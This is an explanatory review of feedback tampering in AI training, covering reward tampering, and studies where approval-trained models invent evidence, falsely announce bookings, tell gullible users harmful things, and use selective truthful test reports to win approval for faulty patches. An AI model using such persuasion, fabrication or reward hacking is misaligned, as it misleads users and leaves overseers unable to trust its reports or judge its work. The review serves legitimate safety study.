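# Honest explanation and feedback tampering: when an AI agent changes the judgment it is rewarded for

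## Why is it hard to tell informing an evaluator from tampering with feedback?

In AI safety research, feedback tampering is illegitimate influence by an AI system (the agent) on the feedback that trains or rewards it. The evaluator is the person or model whose verdict on the agent's work becomes its reward, and approval is a favourable verdict on an action, an answer or a plan. An agent can tamper crudely, by rewriting the file that holds its score, or it can persuade its evaluator to give its work a better grade than it deserves. Such persuasion is hard to tell from honest explanation, because an agent that honestly explains good work can also lead its evaluator to give a better grade. Training should reward, or at least allow, some changes in an evaluator's judgment. These changes are legitimate influence, but researchers have no agreed account of what makes them legitimate.

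### How approval becomes reward

The main setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in the training of most chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote, then show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. One pair in the survey concerns the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions can change and advised the user to check. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was also correct, but the label would be the same if the rater had only liked its careful tone.

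A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score *r*, and the usual assumption ties scores to choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as well as possible. In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. They add the penalty because a language model trained hard enough can score well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. But the penalty doesn't distinguish honest ways of scoring well from dishonest ones.

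In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares answers in place of a human evaluator. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this as a major trend and says that it costs much less than human feedback, and that early studies suggest it does about as well or better on benchmarks. In one well-known version, Constitutional AI, designers write fairly specific principles and a model ranks answers by them. An answer can still influence a model evaluator, because the model has to read the answer before grading it, including any explanation or flattery it contains.

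Approval can also serve as reward more directly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an evaluator who scores each action the agent proposes, and who gives higher scores to actions they prefer after considering long-term consequences. An ordinary learning algorithm can then treat the score as reward and favour whichever action brings the most approval at that step.

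In all these arrangements the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict, which depends on what the evaluator believes about the work. An agent can therefore raise its reward either by doing better work or by making the evaluator think better of the same work, and training strengthens whatever brought approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that RLHF without special measures may lead a language model to try to persuade raters "by any available means", such as flattery, authoritativeness and hiding information. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, point out that a simple lie is sometimes easier to convey than a complicated truth.

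None of this requires the agent to intend anything. Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their definitions of deception and manipulation, and consider instead whether the human responds in a way that benefits the agent, for instance by giving it more reward.

### Two definitions of tampering

Kenton and colleagues take the term "feedback tampering" from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). That paper distinguishes the *intended* reward function, which rewards the task the user actually wants done, from the *implemented* reward function, which the system runs on and which may differ. The user assumes, often implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that under those conditions the implemented function will eventually match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by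 making some of the conditions fail. This is feedback tampering when the agent interferes with how the function is trained or updated.

The running example is a small grid world with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two settings determine how much reward each object gives, and at the start they wrongly reward rocks and not diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. But each setting is also on a tile in the grid, and an agent that steps on the tile flips the setting between −1 and +1. The user requires that the agent not walk around the user or step on the tiles. An ordinary reward-maximising agent, once it has learned the grid well, sets both values to +1 and collects everything. For one diamond and two rocks, it would observe a reward of 3, while the reward the user intended is 1 − 2 = −1.

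Stepping on a floor tile counts as tampering here only because somebody has said that the tile is part of the reward function and that the agent should stay off it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify tampering from a standard model of the environment, which lists only states, actions and rewards. What counts as tampering therefore depends on the user's conditions, and one typical condition they list is that the agent does not tamper with the feedback that trains the reward function. This is circular, but the circularity is harmless for a computer file because everyone knows what an untouched file looks like.

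Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, offer a more formal version, the "corrupt feedback" model. At each step the agent acts and sends the evaluator a query, which may be about the action it is taking or about some other one. The evaluator's answer is the *true feedback*:

D = δ(S, K)

where S is the state of the world, K is the query and δ is the rule by which the evaluator responds. The agent may not receive D, however. It receives the *observed feedback*:

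D̃ = c(S′, K, D)

where S′ is the next state of the world and c is a "corruption function" covering everything that can happen to the answer on its way. Feedback is corrupt when D̃ differs from D.

REALab is a simulated 3D world built on this idea. It stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Uesato and colleagues had agents collect apples in this world, and counted an episode as tampering if the stored value and the value the agent read ever differed by more than 10. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged 1.0 point on the real task, compared with 14.8 for an agent with direct access to the true rewards. So the incentive to tamper is strong enough to shape what a learning system does, at least when the system can directly manipulate the feedback mechanism.

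The agent with direct access also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. Because such accidents happen, Kumar and colleagues don't label individual acts as tampering. They say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback mechanism working. Instead, they judge behavior in aggregate and count an agent as tampering if it produces more corruption than baseline agents do. This is sensible for blocks, but it doesn't help someone who has read one particular explanation decide whether to trust it.

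### What changes when the agent can talk

Both definitions fit an altered register or an altered file. If the number the evaluator wrote down differs from the number that reached the agent, the feedback was corrupted on the way. But if the agent explains its work before the verdict and changes the evaluator's mind, the evaluator sincerely approves and the approval reaches the agent intact. Observed feedback equals true feedback, so there is no corruption to measure. The explanation changed the true feedback itself, because the evaluator's beliefs are part of the state S that the true feedback depends on.

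Honest and dishonest explanations both change what the user believes, and those beliefs change what the user approves of, so a causal diagram would have the same arrows in either case. Under the definition in Everitt and colleagues, the lie can still count as tampering if the user's conditions include something like "the agent does not mislead me". But then the user needs to know what counts as misleading, and the circularity that was harmless for files begins to matter.

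The corrupt-feedback model can be set up to count a lie as corruption. In one of their examples, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". Corruption is then the gap between what the user reports and what the idealised user would report. A successful lie widens this gap, while an honest explanation can narrow it, since a badly informed user's report was already somewhat off. This seems like the right result, and it improves on checking only whether the feedback changed in transit. But someone has to say what the idealised user would think, and the definition already assumes we can tell manipulation from honest explanation.

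Kumar and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They give the example of a supervisor with inaccurate news sources who approves of something they would disapprove of if they knew better. They also note that an agent moving inanimate objects can avoid tampering more easily than one whose task requires it to talk with its supervisor. The experiments by Uesato and colleagues avoid the problem because they assume accurate approval, which a neural network supplies. The 78% figure is therefore evidence that agents will interfere with a feedback channel, but it provides little evidence about persuasion.

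Carroll and colleagues develop the point with a formal model in which a person's "cognitive state" can change. This state includes beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates what the AI does. In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first and scores it −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further exposure +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will always choose to influence him, which most readers will call manipulation.

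The same table of scores also fits a different story, in which Bob dreads a statistics course, finds the first lesson miserable and is then glad of every lesson after it. In this story, the influence looks like education. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to determine the right standard for judging an AI system's behaviour. Their conclusion is tentative and rests on examples, but one such pair of stories is enough to rule out any test that looks only at ratings and how they change.

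Carroll and colleagues examine an objective that forbids influence altogether by requiring the person's cognitive state to develop exactly as it would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. They also point out that for some products, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people want.

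Bob's case mixes changed beliefs with changed wants, but Carroll and colleagues argue that modelling beliefs separately doesn't remove the difficulty. They agree that it seems strange to speak of a changed reward function when only someone's beliefs about the world have changed. But the designer still has to choose an objective that the system can't raise by making the person's beliefs worse.

### An agent that submits patches

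In a simpler case, what the evaluator wants stays fixed. Suppose an agent writes patches to repair or improve a program. Of the patches it submits, 30% are sound and the rest are faulty, and the agent knows which. The evaluator wants only working software. They know the 30% figure but cannot check any single patch, and they approve a patch only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The agent receives reward for each approval. If it says nothing, the evaluator considers each patch 30% likely to be sound and approves none, so all of the agent's reward depends on what it says.

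The agent may report everything it knows about each patch, including faults. It may report selectively, truthfully describing the tests a patch passed but omitting the ones it failed. Or it may lie and describe a faulty patch as sound. Any of these can turn a rejection into an approval without the agent changing a file or a register. A rule against all influence would block the lies, but it would also cause the evaluator to reject sound patches that it would have approved after an honest explanation.

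The candidates for what makes a change in the evaluator's verdict legitimate are these:

- Truthfulness: everything the agent says is true.
- Accuracy: the agent's words bring the evaluator's beliefs closer to the facts.
- Comparison: the verdict agrees with the one the evaluator would have given had the agent said nothing or followed a fixed, harmless policy (the no-influence baseline), or with the one they would give if they knew and understood everything relevant (their informed judgment).
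- Endorsement on reflection: after careful thought, the evaluator accepts the way the agent changed their judgment.
- Manner of persuasion: the agent appeals to the evaluator's capacity to reason and doesn't circumvent it, which is roughly where *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws the line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

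## Do models trained on approval learn to persuade instead of inform?

Models trained on approval can learn to persuade instead of inform. In several experiments, training raised approval without improving the work, and some models won that approval by inventing evidence or telling people what they wanted to hear. It is less clear how readily this happens, partly because the best-known experiment has an important flaw.

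### More approval, but not more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training, on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a version of the language model Llama-2-7B picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the second, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

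For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, which is roughly how their evaluators checked programs. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

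Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

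The last column is the false positive rate. With the task-specific reward model, people accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, and their verdicts overall were less accurate than coin flips. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented evidence that people found convincing, such as made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. A program like that leaves the evaluator with a false belief even though it makes no claims.

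### What happened when the model could read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The texts in the reading task average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the model saw only the first few hundred. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the text. In the critics' rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model that can rarely find the right answer can still earn reward by making its argument sound better.

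Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version with the full text, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. This is the best counter-evidence available, because the reward still came from a model of what people prefer, and training on it made the answers more accurate. Most of the gain came from the full text. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

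The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short in the original training, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, was printed with a reply from the original authors. They say that such cuts are common in training software, and that they withheld the text from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long documents.

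That reply describes hurried evaluators reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the text. The reading result is therefore weak evidence about approval training in general, and better evidence about the narrower case where the agent mostly can't find the truth and the evaluator can't check it. The programming result is stronger evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval, correctness rose and false positives increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

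### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Users, unlike most paid raters, are familiar with the model they rate. Companies have an interest in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because these are free and measure satisfaction directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the conversations. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated model.

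The experiments used four kinds of conversation, in which users asked for support with problems such as drug use or anger, help with a booking, advice on a risky action, or answers to questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to announce reservations it had never made, because users liked hearing that the booking had gone through and gave their ratings before they could find out otherwise. The shopping-assistant experiments in *RLHS* (2025) address this timing problem with simulated hindsight.

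At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic for the support conversations, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of these "gameable" users to 2%. The model learned to identify them from notes about their character and to behave normally with everyone else. In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner called Mateo sends the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. The model suggests exploring the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as open to feedback, but tells him to shout more often when they say he believes the chatbot is infallible. With half the users gameable, the model also learned to use a cue unrelated to gullibility, favourite colour, when it happened to predict who would reward harmful advice.

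Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect this. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. On the first sycophancy benchmark, the original model scored 0.14 and the model that had learned to target the 2% scored 0.13. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training lowered the score to 0.06, which made the model look safer than the original, but did little to reduce the harmful advice in the support conversations. The benchmarks' general questions contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

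Another remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about reservations but learned to talk users out of booking. When one user worried about subtitles at a film festival, it said that reading them can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Little of this is false, and it would be hard for a filter to catch.

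No real users took part, and the booking tool always failed, which made lying easy to learn. The 2% result also comes from a model that had personal notes on its evaluator, which a model facing anonymous raters would lack. Williams and colleagues still expect cruder forms of the problem with paid raters and AI evaluators. A model trained on AI feedback learned to exploit its judge in the baseline condition of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

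### Rewarding changed beliefs and nothing else

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, took quality out of the reward altogether. Their models played the prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court, held between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The reward was

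r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for using the right output format. The prosecutor argued for conviction in every case, so it gained nothing from being right about who was guilty.

Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. With a "stubborn" juror whose belief started at 10%, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The number of different illegitimate strategies per case rose by more than 25%, and invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag, for example, the trained model cited invented surveillance video from a pub. The behavior carried over to simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which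 the models had never trained on.

Of the 42 strategies that Wei and colleagues tracked, those most strongly associated with larger shifts included misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward does not distinguish between these strategies, so training can settle on whichever is easiest to find.

The set-up makes fabrication look more effective than it might otherwise be, because the juror's instructions say that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. A juror who believes this has little reason to doubt an invented witness. An evaluator who checked claims against the record would presumably have accepted fewer fabrications.

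The remedies gave mixed results. Listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt and training on honest examples beforehand both helped at first, but most of the benefit faded once the models were again rewarded for belief change alone. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate strategy worked better. It reduced the number of these strategies by about 56% in both models, while the shift in belief grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. Combining the list and the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, worked best. Illegitimate strategies fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger, and the shift in belief grew by 31% and 49%. So honesty and persuasiveness can improve together, although the models ended up less persuasive than those free to fabricate. The penalty also requires someone to decide in advance which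 strategies are illegitimate, and it removed coercion more easily than distortion.

### Did the models mean to deceive?

A false claim can earn reward whether or not the model represents it as false, so the rise in misleading outputs doesn't show that the model intends to deceive. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model had usually seen too little of the text to know that its answer was wrong.

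Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by asking their models whether fabricated claims were true facts about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same fabrications. They also did worse when the question came in the middle of the trial than when it came on its own. Some of the fabrication therefore looks like a failure to keep track of the evidence rather than lying. But ignorance can't explain all of it. When the prompt listed the forbidden strategies, some reasoning traces showed that the model knew what was forbidden, and it used those strategies anyway. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications but barely changed their use of illegitimate strategies.

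Williams and colleagues let their models reason in a hidden scratchpad and found a similar mixture. Some reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified the harmful answer as if it were good advice. The evaluator is equally misled either way, so a test of legitimate influence that requires proof of intent would miss much of what these studies found.

### When the evaluators are right

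In the experiments so far, the feedback went wrong because someone believed something false or rewarded something harmful. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a case in which the evaluators judge quality correctly and the model still learns the wrong lesson from their feedback.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you": good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers differed in little else, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers usually contained the keyword, it appeared only in the winning answer in 41.21% of the resulting pairs, and only in the losing answer in 0.12%. Rankings by human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% to 1.31%.

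A reward model trained on these rankings learned to reward the keyword itself. Between answers with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, nearly the reverse of the evaluator's own preference. Reinforcement learning on that score raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. A milder method, generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, raised it from 20% to 60%. The same method amplified all nine other biases that Hahm and colleagues tried, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation.

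They built the link between bias and quality into the model on purpose, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 tripled the bias, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias didn't grow. Reward models designed to resist this kind of error either failed to stop the bias or lost much of the gain in quality.

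Suppose the patch-writing agent from the previous section adds a call to one company's paid service, mostly in patches that work. The evaluator rightly approves these patches because they work. Training then reinforces everything the approved patches have in common, including that call. This can happen even if the evaluator believes nothing false about any patch. An evaluator who notices the call may still prefer a working patch to a broken one, and so might one who knew everything about both.

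This therefore doesn't count as tampering under a definition based on false belief, and comparing each verdict with the evaluator's informed judgment doesn't reveal a problem either. In the corrupt-feedback model, the evaluator answers the query accurately and the answer arrives unchanged. The agent influences the query, because its outputs determine which pairs the evaluator compares.

A defender of the belief-based definition could say that the evaluator doesn't know what their choice will teach the model, and that someone who did might reject both answers. This is a fair reply, but it requires informed judgment to cover the effects of training as well as the merits of the work, and few evaluators can know those effects. Another possible view is that nobody tampered with anything, and the fault lies in asking which answer is better without asking why. That fits one of the experiments well,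 in which Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with four outside reward models that had no preference for the keyword, and the bias still grew because the better answers carried it. It fits less well where the reward model learned to favour what its evaluator disliked, since there the feedback had come to misrepresent the preferences of the person or model that gave it.

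## Is it enough that everything the agent says is true?

The simplest way to separate honest explanation from tampering is a rule about what the agent says, but such a rule isn't enough. The strictest version would let the agent assert only things that are true and that it believes, and offer only sound arguments (valid arguments with true premises). This would have forbidden much of what the models in the last section did, such as inventing statistics and announcing reservations they had never made. But an agent can win approval for a lot of faulty work without saying anything false, even from an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows the agent's strategy.

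### What a truthfulness rule checks

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish truthfulness from honesty:

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.

Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

They would base standards for AI on truthfulness, because checking honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and it is unclear whether some systems have beliefs at all. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded in training for a false statement and penalised for dishonesty can avoid the penalty by coming to believe the statement. A truthfulness standard also makes it unnecessary to find out why a model said something false. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes repeating a misconception only because training made those words likely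 from choosing a statement because it misleads, but a truthfulness standard treats both as failures.

The standard that Evans and colleagues propose is deliberately narrow. It does not depend on the system's reasons for making a statement or on how any particular listener reacts, and it almost always lets the system stay silent. This makes it fairly easy to apply, because a checker can assess each of the agent's claims in context without tracing what the listener went on to believe or do. Since nobody always knows the truth, the standard requires systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. An agent that says its patch passed a test when the patch failed it breaks this rule, whatever the agent's motives.

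Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be "broadly" truthful, which includes not using true statements to mislead, but they leave this out of the standard because it is too vague to enforce. They present the narrow rule as a good first step for governing AI. It may well be one, but it misses too much to serve as a test of legitimate influence.

### How true reports win approval for faulty work

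In the earlier example, an agent submits patches, 30% of them sound, and an evaluator approves only those they think are at least 50% likely to be sound. In this version, the evaluator can't verify the agent's opinion of a patch but can verify the result of an automated test. The agent chooses one test for all its patches and reports every result truthfully, and the evaluator knows how reliable the test is.

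The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) solved this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* for a prosecutor and a judge, using the same numbers. The prosecutor must report the investigation's full outcome but may choose which investigation to run.

If the agent chose a perfect test, only the sound patches would pass, and the evaluator would approve 30%. The agent does better with a more lenient test. Suppose every sound patch passes, and so does a share *q* of the faulty ones. Then

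P(pass) = 0.3 + 0.7q

P(sound | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The evaluator approves a patch that passed only if the chance that it is sound is at least 0.5. This requires 0.7*q* to be at most 0.3, so *q*, the share of faulty patches that pass, can be at most 3/7. The agent wants as many passes as possible, so it chooses a test that 3/7 of faulty patches pass. The share of all patches that pass is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the chance that a passing patch is sound is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A patch that fails is certainly faulty, because every sound one passes. Approval has risen from 0% to 60%, and half of the approved patches are faulty.

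No other test would win more approval. A rational evaluator's possible beliefs after seeing the result, weighted by how likely they are, must average to the evaluator's starting belief. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If each approval needs a belief of at least 0.5, the evaluator can approve at most 60% of patches.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the persuader gains at least as much in this set-up as in any other form of communication with the same rational listener, including one where lying carries no penalty. So if the evaluator knows the agent's strategy and reasons correctly about it, the agent can't gain more by lying than by giving a well-chosen true report. The evaluator is right no more often than when they rejected every patch.

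The result assumes that the evaluator approves at exactly 50%, but this hardly matters. If they needed slightly more, the agent could choose a slightly stricter test and still win approval just under 60% of the time. A more important assumption is that the agent is committed to its reporting policy, meaning that it chooses the test beforehand and can't change it or misreport the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption, but they give real cases that come close to it. For instance, major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

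A trained model is loosely committed, since it keeps following the same policy until someone retrains it. But the evaluator would also have to know that policy, and few raters do, which makes the problem worse. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that only sound patches pass would approve every patch that passed, so the agent could get 100% approval by using a test that every patch passes. The 60% limit applies to a very well-informed evaluator.

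### Does the lenient test deceive anyone?

Some formal definitions count the agent's behavior as deception, even though its reports are all true and the evaluator believes exactly what the evidence supports.

Under the definition used in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The paper defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

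None of the conditions for deception requires the agent to say anything. In one of the paper's games, a player has a 90% chance of being strong and can either defend or retreat, and an opponent attacks anyone who retreats. A weak player would rather retreat, but it earns 2 points if it defends and isn't attacked, and only 1 if it retreats and is attacked. So it always defends, and the opponent treats it as strong. The weak player has deceived the opponent without making any statement that a truthfulness rule could check.

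The lenient test appears to meet all three conditions whenever a faulty patch passes. The evaluator acts as if the patch were sound, and would have rejected it if they had seen the fault. The agent chose the test to get that approval and knows the patch is faulty. The evaluator could object that they never believed the patch was sound, only that it had a 50% chance of being sound.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines deception in terms of degrees of belief. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. In one of Sobel's examples, a sender always sends message B in one state of the world and sometimes sends it in the other. Sending B in that other state is deceptive, even if the listener knows the sender's strategy and interprets B correctly. The report "it passed" fits the same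 pattern if the agent could have revealed the fault in a way the evaluator would believe.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses whether a misleading signal is still deceptive once its audience has allowed for it. Under Sobel's definition it can be, which seems right for the patches. Knowing that half of the passing patches are faulty keeps the evaluator from being overconfident, but doesn't help them identify the faulty ones. Both definitions depend on what the listener comes to believe, so applying them takes more than checking statements one by one.

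Sahbane and colleagues show that software can screen for deception in very small games. Their "shield" tests each policy the agent might adopt and allows only those that deceive nobody in any possible situation. In both games, the agent learned the best honest policy. But the shield needs a complete model of the game and a safe starting policy, and checking every situation may be impractical in larger problems.

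### When silence counts as bad news

A sceptical evaluator may be able to counter an agent's selective reporting. In models called disclosure games, which Sobel traces to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, the sender can withhold information but can't make false claims.

Suppose every patch goes through ten tests, and the agent wants the evaluator to think as well of each patch as possible. If a patch passes all ten, the agent shows all ten results. So when the agent shows nothing, the evaluator can infer that the patch passed nine at most. An agent with nine passes then does better to show them than to let the evaluator assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to eight passes, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. The evaluator ends up treating every missing result as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by leaving one out.

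Evans and colleagues propose something similar, which they call "truthfulness amplification". A user who suspects that a truthful system is misleading them asks follow-up questions, such as "Would I change my mind after a day of research?" The system must then admit the problem or refuse to answer. Evans and colleagues hope that most systems would answer, because refusing would look suspicious. If the evaluator asked our agent whether it knew of any fault in a patch, and approved the patch only if the agent said no, the approval rate would fall from 60% to 30% and all the approved patches would be sound.

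This works only under certain conditions:

- The evaluator can verify the agent's claims, or something else prevents false ones.
- The evaluator knows that the agent has the relevant information. Sobel points out that partial disclosure can survive when this isn't common knowledge.
- The evaluator knows which way the agent wants to sway them.
- The evaluator notices what is missing and assumes the worst.
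- Giving and reading the full information costs little.

A human rater usually meets the third condition, since an agent trained on approval obviously gains from approval. Most raters probably don't meet the others. Raters as hurried as those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues can't verify much or read a full account of every check. Raters also can't easily tell whether a model is hiding a fault or never found it, so if they assumed that every unmentioned fault was hidden, they would punish models that honestly missed one. The answers to some of the most useful follow-up questions are also hard to verify. Evans and colleagues say that without reliable tools for looking inside a model, an evaluator has only indirect evidence about whether it truthfully answered "Is that everything you know about the topic?"

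Unravelling also can't fix the lenient test if test results are all the evaluator can verify. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the sender conceal results doesn't change the outcome, provided the listener knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports. The agent has to reveal the results it has, but not look for more informative ones. An evaluator who wants to avoid the 60% outcome therefore needs some say in how the agent tests its work as well as how it reports the results.

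### Language models trained as persuaders

Language models can learn to persuade in settings modelled on this theory, although the evidence that they learn the theory's particular strategy is weaker. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) took claims from four collections of human debates and arguments and had one model, the persuader, argue for each claim. Another model, the receiver, rated its support for the claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader's reward was how far the receiver's rating moved towards support.

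Among models with no special training, DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest persuader, moving the receiver by an average of 0.23 points in a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Cheng and You trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 2,700 examples. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points against the receiver used in training. Under one of the two training methods, it also rose against two other receivers, from 1.34 to 1.67 and from 0.80 to 0.86, so the model had learned more than how to exploit a single listener. With only one message, the trained model still moved the receiver used in training by just 0.03 points.

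Cheng and You describe their subject as persuasion by truthful, selective disclosure. A language model classified the strategies in the messages, and the most common were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact. But an appeal to evidence can be false, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the messages are true. The receiver also isn't told the policy behind the message, though Kamenica and Gentzkow's model depends on the receiver knowing it. A rational listener's belief shouldn't rise on average, so some of the gains may come from credulous receivers rather than clever choices about what to disclose. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations and concluded that the receiver's changes of view were reasonable in direction and size. That is some evidence against credulity, but those conversations all used the same pair of models, and the receiver was the least persuadable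 of the three tested.

### True answers that mislead

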